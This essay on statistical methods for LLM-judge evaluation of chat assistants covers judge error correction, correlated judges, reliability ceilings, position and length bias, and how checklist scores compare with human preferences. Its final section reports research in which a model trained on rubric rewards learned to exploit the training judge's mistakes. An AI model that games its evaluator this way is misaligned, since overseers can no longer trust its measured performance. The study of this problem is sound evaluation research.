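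The judge's errors do less harm to a comparison of two assistants than to a single assistant's rate. If the judge errs equally often for both assistants and $q_0+q_1$ exceeds 1, the better assistant still scores higher on average. The errors shrink the measured gap between the assistants, but they weaken the evidence by less than this suggests, because they also shrink the variation that comes from real differences between conversations. If errors are independent, checklists have 11 items, true rates vary by 32 points between conversations and the assistants' rates have a correlation of 0.5, the judge in the example needs about 44% more conversations than a perfect judge to provide the same evidence.

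The judge's errors can also change which assistant wins a conversation, especially when the scores are close. Suppose A truly satisfies seven of eleven checklist items and B satisfies six. If this judge's errors are independent, A wins the conversation only 55% of the time, and otherwise it ties or loses about equally often.

### Correcting for known error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

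$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For A this gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70, or 60%. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates by having people mark some of the items as well. If people find $m_1$ satisfied and $m_0$ unsatisfied items in this sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

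$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\operatorname{SE}(\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

Lee and colleagues write the first term as $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$, which assumes independent verdicts. For checklist items, the evaluator should use the standard error calculated over conversations instead, and should draw the human-labelled items from many different conversations.

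The correction can make the standard error much larger. If A's reported rate has a standard error of 1.0 points and there are 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points. Even with unlimited conversations it would be 3.4 points, because the uncertainty from the 200 labels would remain. Ten times as many labels, with the original number of conversations, would reduce it to 1.8 points.

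A comparison needs far fewer labels. If the judge has the same error rates for both assistants, subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

A mistake in estimating the judge's error rates rescales the gap between the assistants slightly instead of moving each assistant's rate by several points. With the same 200 labels and a paired standard error of 1.0 points for the reported gap, the corrected gap is 10 points with a standard error of 1.6. The labels hardly affect the conclusion about whether the gap differs from zero.

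Lee and colleagues extend the correction to wins, ties and losses by putting the judge's error rates for every pair of categories into a matrix and multiplying the reported shares by its inverse. Three outcomes require estimating six error rates, such as how often the judge calls a true tie a win, so rare outcomes need many labels.

### When the judge errs differently for the two assistants

Suppose A and B both satisfy 50% of their checklist items, but A writes more confidently. The judge passes 90% of the satisfied items for both, but it wrongly passes 30% of A's unsatisfied items and only 20% of B's. A's reported rate is then 60% and B's is 55%. More conversations would only make this false 5-point gap look more certain. Even if B's true rate were 55%, A would still appear ahead, by 60% to 58.5%.

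Applying one correction to both assistants enlarges the false gap. If the evaluator pools the human labels and estimates a specificity of 75%, the formula gives 53.8% for A and 46.2% for B, a gap of 7.7 points. Estimating the error rates separately for each assistant removes the bias, but the calibration errors then no longer cancel. With 200 labels per assistant, the interval around the gap would extend at least 11 points either way, regardless of the number of conversations.

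Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it compares a model before and after a change, provided the biases are the same for both versions. This is a reasonable starting assumption for the assistants trained by Suh and colleagues, which all began as copies of one small model, but training changed how they write. Participants in the user study often described the SFTUser assistant's replies as personal and natural, and the RPUser1 assistant's as polished but stiff and full of bullet points. A judge biased towards either style could make more mistakes in that assistant's favour.

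All four trained assistants learned to score well with the same two training judges, and the evaluation judges may share some of those judges' preferences. Any shared preferences would favour the trained assistants over the untrained one, but would affect comparisons among the four much less.

### What a vote of three judges buys

If three judges each mark 85% of items correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is correct with probability

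$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94.$$

Majority voting also restores much of the lost gap. If three independent judges each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, their majority vote has a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 89.6%. A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 8.7 points, instead of 7 with a single judge.

Taking a majority vote among judges improves accuracy less when they all get some of the same items wrong. Suppose three judges are all wrong on the same 10% of items, and each makes independent mistakes on another 5%. Each judge is 85% accurate, and the majority is right only 89% of the time. If the judges always made the same mistakes, voting would not improve accuracy.

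Language models do share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine judges on a classification task with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the examples, or 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced less than one. The paper converts the correlation into an effective number of judges,

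$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation. The denominator is the design effect from clustered data. For these nine judges the result is 2.18.

The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Treating their ten votes on each pair of replies as separate observations would understate the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. Unanimous verdicts also call for caution, because judges can agree by making the same mistake.

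Under one standard model of correlated errors, a majority vote of three judges who are each 85% accurate is correct about 90% of the time if the correlation is 0.206, and about 87% if it is 0.391. These correlations come from other tasks, so the results are only a rough guide to the accuracy of the vote in the study by Suh and colleagues.

Choosing judges from three companies probably helps somewhat. On one data set in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, error correlations were 0.19 higher between judges from the same model family than between judges from different families. Even so, the ten judges there were equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones.

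### Why more prompts can't fix a single judge

Judges also differ in which assistants they favour. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how much this matters with about 350,000 judgements of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges scored the systems' replies from 0 to 5, three times each, using one general rubric. The prompts came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely.

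Anand's model treats each score as a sum of effects from the system's quality, the prompt's difficulty, and the judge's strictness. It also includes interactions, since a system may do unusually well on one prompt and a judge may score one system unusually high. The rest is noise from one run to the next.

When two systems answer the same prompts and face the same judges, hard prompts and strict judges affect both equally and cancel. Only the parts that involve a particular system remain. With $n$ prompts, $k$ judges and $r$ runs, the error variance of a system's average score is

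$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sp}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{spj}^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nkr},$$

where $s$ stands for system, $p$ for prompt and $j$ for judge, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise between runs. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between systems, $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$. It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8.

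The second term, $\sigma_{sj}^2/k$, doesn't contain the number of prompts. If a judge is too fond of one system, asking it about another thousand prompts only measures its fondness more precisely. With one judge and unlimited prompts, all the other error terms disappear and the reliability reaches a ceiling of

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2}.$$

This ceiling depends on which judges the evaluator might have used. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a duplicate of another judge, run through a different provider. Without these three, the panel has six current models.

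| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 / 1 |

The last column assumes 30 prompts and three runs. The MT-Bench ceiling for current judges is 0.798 before rounding, so a single judge falls just short of 0.8 with any number of prompts. The estimates are fairly uncertain, and the 95% interval for that ceiling is 0.68 to 0.87.

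Averaging over several judges divides $\sigma_{sj}^2$ by the number of judges. Anand checked this by grouping judges at random, and the remaining variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the prediction. By this rule, three judges would raise the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.60 to 0.82 on the wider panel and from 0.80 to 0.92 on the current one. Running the same judge several times helps much less, because it reduces only the noise between runs. With 360 judgements per system on MT-Bench, the best split was 60 prompts, six judges and a single run.

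The scoring instructions can matter as much as the number of judges. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for some subjects, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matching data. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

All of these scores came from overall ratings, so it is an open question whether checklists have a higher or lower ceiling. Checklist scores may well depend less on the judge, because a narrow question, such as whether an essay exceeds 1,200 words, leaves little room for taste. But when Anand tried a checklist version while selecting prompts, it separated the systems about four times worse than the general rubric, and Anand dropped it. That trial used only five systems and one judge, so it couldn't measure disagreement between judges.

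The ceiling also depends on the systems being compared. Anand's systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones. In an analysis of only ten current frontier models, real differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. Five versions of the same small model may be even harder to separate, though judges may also disagree less about assistants that write alike.

### Side-by-side judging and the first position

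Judges disagree much less about systems when they choose between two replies than when they score each reply separately. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts, with each pair of replies shown in both orders. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling for a single judge was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The systems varied widely in quality, which makes high reliability easier to reach, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the models from 2023. Even 0.934, the low end of the 95% interval, is above the MT-Bench ceiling for pointwise scoring.

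The judge chose a system's reply 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. Two equally good systems would appear to win about 54% to 46% if the same one always came first. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so subtracting a flat 8.6 points would not correct it. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias. Choosing the order at random removes it on average but leaves some extra noise.

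Counting checklist items avoids position bias. But if checklists behave like overall ratings, judges may disagree more about which assistant is better.

High reliability doesn't make a verdict correct, because judges that share a bias, such as a preference for long replies, can agree with one another and still be wrong. Anand also analysed SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts' scores rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

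### Intervals that leave out the judge and the prompt

An interval based on one judge and one set of instructions estimates how that judge, given those instructions, would rate more conversations. Readers usually want to know how any competent judge would rate them. Solomon Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tests how much the two can differ, using 4,676 Chatbot Arena comparisons, three judges and five wordings of the judging instructions. It treats the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value.

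Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained this average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Training runs showed the same pattern. Intervals that also allowed for variation between judges and wordings contained the average at least 95% of the time.

In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety application, which covered 141 replies from four models, differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% came from wording affecting the judges differently.

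Using three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Adding one wording is therefore a better use of money than repeating the same wording many times.

Anand found a similar problem with the bootstrap. Resampling only the prompts gave intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow, because every resample kept the same judge.

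The WildBench intervals from Suh and colleagues can still be correct for what they measure, the majority verdict of three named judges following one set of instructions. Messing's intervals would be too wide for that verdict, but they are appropriate for the broader claim that one assistant satisfies more checklist items than another, whoever does the marking. Evaluators can check this broader claim without new marking by computing the win rate separately for each judge from the existing item marks.

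### Length and self-preference

On the three public prompt sets, Anand found that reply length and score had correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 among replies to the same prompt. Length explained 13% to 17% of the score differences between systems. Longer replies may deserve some of this advantage, because they can contain more useful content. But the correlation was near zero (−0.004) on Anand's own prompts, which set explicit requirements for format and length.

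Clear requirements seem to keep judges from rewarding length for its own sake. Checklists provide such requirements, but many WildBench items are vaguer. A long reply has more chances to mention what is on a checklist, and an item about whether an explanation is detailed rewards length directly. WildBench has a rule that turns some narrow wins by longer replies into ties, but a count of satisfied items is not adjusted for length.

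Users differ in how much detail they want, so a judge that consistently prefers the longer reply will misjudge which reply some of them would prefer. Evaluators should report the average length of each assistant's replies so readers can see whether the winner also writes longer ones.

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour replies from its own model or model family, had a much smaller effect. In Anand's data it accounted for 0.8% to 4.8% of the disagreement between judges about which systems were better. It matters most when the judge and one of the assistants are from the same model family. No judge on the evaluation panel is from the same family as the Qwen assistants trained by Suh and colleagues.

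### Using a small human-labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a judge without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. The judge scores a large set of $N$ conversations, and people and the judge both score a smaller set of $n$. The evaluator adds the average difference between the human and judge scores in the small set to the judge's average in the large one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j),$$

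where $J$ is the judge's score and $H$ the human score. The scores can be fractions, so the method works for satisfaction rates and for win rates with ties.

To compare two assistants, the evaluator can use the margin between them in each conversation as the score. Suppose the judge puts A ahead by an average of 7 points in 1,000 conversations. In another 100, chosen at random, people also mark both replies, and A's average lead is 8 points according to the judge but 5 according to the people. The correction is −3 points, so the estimated lead is 4 points. This works even when the judge errs more often in A's favour, because the correction estimates the judge's average error in the margin.

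If the two sets don't overlap, the standard error is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat\theta) = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{n}}.$$

If the judge's margins in the example have a standard deviation of 30 points, and the differences between human and judge margins have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 2.2 points and the lead of 4 points is not significant. The 100 human margins alone would give a standard error of 3.2 points if their standard deviation were 32. Using the judge improves precision here, but it wouldn't if the judge's margins were only loosely related to the human ones.

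The labelled conversations must resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled set has a different true rate from the rest. For example, the judge described earlier correctly marks 90% of satisfied items and 80% of unsatisfied ones. If people label an easy set with a true rate of 70%, the judge marks 69% of its items as satisfied, so the correction is +1 point. Adding this to the judge's 55% for B gives 56%, but B's true rate is 50%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity would still give 50%, because the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. That formula fails when reply length or style changes the error rates, so Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long replies.

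Human labels can be more useful on their own than as a way to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses for the error-rate correction, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. A judge that is equally accurate on satisfied and unsatisfied items must be right at least 85% of the time to be worth correcting, and at 85% the correction helps only if the true rate is 50%. At 90% accuracy, it helps if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

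The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the human votes to correct GPT-4.1 mini's win rates for six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate assistants of similar quality.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an assistant fails fewer than 25% of its checklist items, using a judge that flags 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the satisfied items. An assistant exactly at the limit would have 27.5% of its items flagged. The test sets a stricter threshold to allow for uncertainty in the judge's verdicts and error rates. With 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of them failures,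 the assistant passes only if the judge flags fewer than 22.1% of its items, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 17%. A test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below about 18%, so adding this judge doesn't improve the test.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference usually detected acceptable models more often than this test. They still consider the error rates useful for showing what kind of mistake a judge makes and helping evaluators choose a better judge. A test given the exact error rates performed best, so much of the difficulty lies in estimating them from few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses this by using constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together within set limits.

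All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. If the people marking the items make mistakes, the calibration measures how well the judge agrees with those people, not how accurate it is, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. An evaluator who knows the human error rates can correct for them too, but only if people and the judge make mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful when a checklist item is vague or an answer is confident but false, because either could mislead both people and the judge.

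## Whether satisfaction rates, win rates and human preferences agree

Even if the judge marks every checklist item correctly, people may prefer the assistant with the lower satisfaction rate, because the checklist can miss what they care about. Suh and colleagues report satisfaction rates and win rates for all their assistants, but human preferences for only three.

### Satisfaction rates and win rates on WildBench

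The table covers all ten assistants that started from the 3B model. One of them, called Static here, had no simulator and learned from real WildChat conversations by writing one reply at a time.

| Assistant | Satisfaction rate | Win rate against Initial |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 51.1% ± 2.0 | |
| RPUser1 | 53.6% ± 2.0 | 55.4% ± 2.7 |
| RPUser2 | 56.6% ± 2.0 | 59.9% ± 2.7 |
| RPUser3 with Qwen3-14B | 57.5% ± 2.0 | 60.0% ± 2.7 |
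| RPUser3 | 57.7% ± 2.0 | 61.3% ± 2.7 |
| RPUser3 with Qwen3-32B | 59.2% ± 2.0 | 63.3% ± 2.7 |
| SFTUser, 7B | 60.7% ± 2.0 | 67.9% ± 2.6 |
| Static | 61.0% | 67.9% ± 2.6 |
| SFTUser (14B) | 61.5% ± 1.8 | 68.4% ± 2.6 |
| SFTUser, 32B | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 75.0% ± 2.4 |

Every ± figure here is the half-width of a 95% interval, so the figures for satisfaction rates are about twice the published standard errors. Measured this way, the intervals for satisfaction rates are only about a quarter narrower than those for win rates.

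Satisfaction rates and win rates rise together. In the main comparison, win rates exceed 50% by 1.7 to 2.2 points for each point of satisfaction gained over Initial. The direct matches fit the same order. SFTUser beat RPUser1, RPUser2 and RPUser3 with win rates of 63.9%, 60.0% and 58.5%. RPUser2 and RPUser3 beat RPUser1 with win rates of 55.2% and 56.6%, and RPUser3 was roughly level with RPUser2, with a win rate of 51.0%.

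Suh and colleagues found the same order with a smaller 1.5B starting model. The untrained model had a satisfaction rate of 33.5%. The other four assistants had rates of 36.1%, 37.8%, 39.1% and 42.9% (SFTUser), and their win rates against the untrained model were 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0%, respectively. In all 37 pairings across the two starting models, the assistant with the higher satisfaction rate also had a win rate above 50%.

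The satisfaction rates and win rates come from the same item marks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the judges wrongly passed some of SFTUser's items, both of its rates would rise. The agreement does show that none of these assistants combined many narrow wins with a few large losses often enough to reverse a result.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how closely two assistants' satisfaction rates move together across conversations. If the margins between SFTUser and Initial were normally distributed, an average lead of 10.4 points and a win rate of 68.4% would imply a standard deviation of about 22 points. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.75 between the two rates, higher than the 0.5 that seemed plausible earlier. Real margins probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would make the correlation lower.

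### People preferred the same assistant, but by less

The user study produced three win rates, with intervals from resampling whole conversations.

| Comparison | WildBench win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFTUser against Initial | 68.4% (65.8 to 71.0) | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |
| SFTUser against RPUser1 | 63.9% (61.2 to 66.6) | 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1) |
| RPUser1 against Initial | 55.4% (52.7 to 58.1) | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |

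SFTUser ranked first of the three both in the user study and on WildBench. RPUser1 beat Initial on WildBench (55.4%) but was level with it in the user study (50.6%). That gap is only about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In the other two comparisons, the user study and WildBench had the same winner but different win rates. Those gaps are 4.4 standard errors (68.4% and 58.1%) and 2.7 standard errors (63.9% and 57.3%), so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

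SFTUser's margins in the human study were about half its margins on the benchmark. If RPUser1's margin were also halved, its human win rate would be 52.7%, well inside the study's interval, so we don't need a special explanation for RPUser1. It may have a small advantage that about 90 participants were too few to detect.

People's margins were smaller even though the study used only writing tasks, which should have widened the gap between SFTUser and RPUser1. On WildBench, SFTUser's lead over RPUser1 in satisfaction was 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role playing and 10.2 in editing, compared with 7.9 overall. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics or in coding and debugging. A benchmark with more mathematics would therefore have shown a smaller advantage for SFTUser.

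The writing tasks may still have been easier than WildBench's. Almost any assistant can draft a blog post about learning a language, whereas WildBench leaves out requests that are easy for most models.

Differences in taste are a more likely cause. One participant preferred Initial because its replies were "straight to the point", while another chose RPUser1 because it wrote a slightly longer letter. Some participants found SFTUser's writing too long or too literary. A checklist rarely has an item on brevity unless the user asked for a short reply. Three judges applying the same checklist also have no reason to differ the way 283 people do.

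If half of people's choices were effectively random and the other half followed the WildBench pattern, the expected human win rates would be 59.2%, 57.0% and 52.7%, all inside the observed intervals. A win rate can't show whether the effectively random choices were careless or reflected real differences in taste.

The live format could have shifted the result in either direction. SFTUser's win rate stayed above 50% at every turn against both opponents and tended to rise over the conversation, as one would hope after training on whole conversations. But continuing each conversation from the chosen reply may have helped the weaker assistant.

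### What a single final reply can't show

WildBench tests only the last reply. To test whole conversations without people, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with every simulator. One of these, SFTUser2, was trained on a later collection of real conversations and was not used to train the assistants. The two judges used in training scored the conversations, and the table gives their average scores out of 100.

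| Simulator in the test | Initial | RPUser1 | RPUser2 | RPUser3 | SFTUser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPUser1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| RPUser2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| RPUser3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| SFTUser | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| SFTUser2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with SFTUser has the highest score in every row. The one trained with RPUser1 nearly matches it when RPUser1 is also the test simulator, but trails by almost 10 points when the test uses SFTUser or SFTUser2. Suh and colleagues therefore propose testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with, as a practical substitute for testing them with people.

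Scores from simulated conversations are only a partial substitute for human preferences. RPUser1 scores 12 points above Initial even with the two simulators trained on real users' messages, but people had no clear preference between the two assistants. The judges that produce these scores also rewarded the assistants during training, so part of the gain may come from training the assistants to score well with those judges.

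WildBench can miss differences that appear in tests with simulators. Static is level with SFTUser on WildBench, with a win rate of 49.3% ± 2.8 against it, but scores 0.9 to 2.2 points lower with every simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours Static because Static was trained on exactly the same format, a real conversation that needs one more reply. They didn't test Static with people, so we don't know which result users would confirm.

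### How much the correlation with Chatbot Arena proves

Suh and colleagues support their use of WildBench by citing its correlation with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from human votes. They give $r^2 = 0.94$, but Lin and colleagues report $r = 0.940$ for WB-Score, the overall score from 1 to 10, so $r^2$ is 0.88. The 95% intervals in this table use the standard approximation for a correlation.

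| Measure | Top 6 models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward, three baselines | 0.984 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.973 (0.91 to 0.99) |
| WB-Score | 0.955 (0.64 to 0.99) | 0.940 (0.82 to 0.98) |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the top models because future models will compete with those. This is sensible, but with only six models, the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.7 for WB-Score. Average reply length alone correlated at 0.55 with the ratings over the 14 models.

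Suh and colleagues used neither WB-Score nor WB-Reward. WB-Score rates a response overall and WB-Reward compares two responses, and in both cases the judge could look beyond the checklist. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the choice of conversations than for counting satisfied checklist items. They also cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

A larger problem is that the models in this test were very unequal. The 23 models with Arena ratings in the published WildBench results range from 980 to 1,293 points. On this scale, a difference of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

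$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

so the best of them should beat the worst 86% of the time. Almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. SFTUser's human win rate of 58.1% against Initial corresponds to a difference of only 57 points.

We can use a benchmark's correlation with the ratings to estimate its likely error when comparing two models. The 23 ratings have a standard deviation of about 78 points. If the correlation is $r$, predicting a rating from the benchmark gives an error with a standard deviation of about $78\sqrt{1-r^2}$ points. For the difference between two models, the standard deviation of the error is $\sqrt2$ times as large.

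| Correlation | Typical error for one model | Typical error for a difference | As a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.973 | 18 points | 26 points | 53.7% |
| 0.940 | 27 points | 38 points | 55.4% |

So a benchmark with a correlation of 0.94 could easily favour one of two equally popular models by as much as WildBench favoured RPUser1 over Initial. This estimate may overstate the error for assistants trained from the same small model, because they probably share many of the traits that distort benchmark scores.

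In the published results, models with similar scores can rank differently on WB-Reward and in the Arena. WB-Reward ranks four neighbouring models in the order Qwen1.5-72B, Command R+, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large. Their Arena ratings, in that order, are 1,143, 1,155, 1,169 and 1,158, so people's votes reverse the order in five of the six pairs. This is an extreme case, and some of the rating differences are too small to be reliable, but the overall correlation would have been little help to a reader choosing among these four.

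### Checklists and preferences from the same people

EuroExec allows a more direct comparison because each expert used several methods on the same replies: marking a checklist, scoring five general qualities from 1 to 5, and ranking all the replies by preference. Arnal and colleagues then compared the resulting orders with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

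| Orders compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| One expert's preferences and quality scores | 0.77 |
| One expert's preferences and checklist | 0.67 |
| One expert's checklist and quality scores | 0.68 |
| Two experts' preferences | 0.34 |
| Two experts' quality scores | 0.35 |
| Two experts' checklists | 0.43 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.67 means that an expert's checklist and preferences put about five pairs in six in the same order. The experts gave all three judgements on the same replies, so an overall impression may have influenced how they marked the checklist. Two experts agreed on only about two pairs in three when ranking by preference, and slightly more often when using the checklist. The order therefore depended more on the expert than on the method.

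Averaging over 413 questions removes much of this disagreement. Fable 5 (61.9%) and GPT-5.5 (58.4%) have the highest checklist rates, and GLM-5.2 (42.9%) and Mistral Large (37.8%) have the lowest. Ranking the models by how often experts put them first gives the same order, except that Mistral Large (5.7%) is just ahead of GLM-5.2 (5.0%). But the sizes of the gaps differ. Fable 5 is only 3.5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on the checklists, yet experts ranked it first more than twice as often, on 49.5% of questions against 22.5%.

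The checklist gaps were larger with a model judge than with the experts. When DeepSeek v4-Pro marked the same replies, Fable 5 scored 61.0%, almost the same as with the experts, but GPT-5.5 fell to 51.1% and Mistral Large to 27.2%. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 was 9.9 points instead of 3.5. If the WildBench judges behave similarly, that could be another reason their margins were larger than people's.

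*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with practising attorneys mentioned earlier, favours preferences more strongly. The average rank correlation with the intended order of the three quality levels was 0.908 for side-by-side choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. The gap was smaller on single judgements, where the better answer won 66.9% of the time with side-by-side choices and 54.2% with rubrics. Side-by-side choices also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

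The researchers produced the three levels by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers of different quality, so "better" here reflects their intent rather than what a client would find useful. A rubric that rewards the presence of particular facts won't distinguish the levels if the weaker answers contain the same facts in worse prose.

For code, *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well a judge could predict which of two replies people preferred. Scoring each reply separately on a list of criteria and comparing the totals was right 47.5% of the time, while the judge was right about 60% of the time with no criteria. With criteria from another method, RRD, the best result from separate scoring was 55.0%, but comparing the two replies on each criterion raised it to 61.8%. This suggests that separate scoring loses much of the information in a list of criteria, which is a concern for any win rate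 based on counting satisfied items.

A rubric can also bring a model's verdicts closer to people's. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) compared the two on 2,000 pairs of search-result sets and found that they agreed on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Giving all the criteria equal weight lowered agreement by only 0.3 points, but removing the criteria for faults lowered it by 6.5. This suggests that a checklist needs items on what a reply should avoid, although the study tested search results rather than chat replies.

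### When training raises one measure and lowers the other

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether training on checklists improves both satisfaction rates and win rates. They measured satisfaction rates on InFoBench and FollowBench, which check explicit requirements, and win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard compares a model's responses with GPT-4's on difficult user queries.

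| Model | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.1% | 82.6% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| After checklist training (RLCF) | 84.1% | 84.4% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| After training with the Skywork reward model | 82.0% | 79.4% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training | 74.8% | 56.8% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| After imitating replies in WildChat | 79.5% | 68.4% | 8.8% | 9.4% |

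Checklist training raised all four figures. After adjusting for length and style, the Arena-Hard score rose from 42.8% to 48.4%. This gain was larger than the unadjusted one, so longer or more heavily formatted replies don't explain it. On FollowBench, the share of replies that met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%.

With other training methods, satisfaction rates and win rates moved in opposite directions. Training with Skywork, a model that predicts which reply people will prefer, produced the largest rise in AlpacaEval win rate but lowered the FollowBench satisfaction rate by 3.2 points. For the model without instruction training, imitating WildChat replies raised the FollowBench rate by 11.6 points but more than halved the Arena-Hard win rate. The benchmarks also use different requests and judges, so the choice of measure doesn't fully explain these disagreements.

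Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, found a similar split using WildBench's overall score instead of a count of items. One round of a competing method, which builds its training pairs from the model's own replies, lowered a 7B model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 46.3 but raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.7% to 40.4%. Their own method, which learns from replies that real users complained about, raised the score to 51.7 and the win rate to 46.6%.

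### Training on checklists like those in the test

A satisfaction rate is least trustworthy when the assistant was trained on similar checklists, because training rewards whatever gets a criterion marked as satisfied. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, rewarding it for satisfying criteria. One judge marked the criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the marks.

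Mahmoud and colleagues found that with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the assistant increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Among criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

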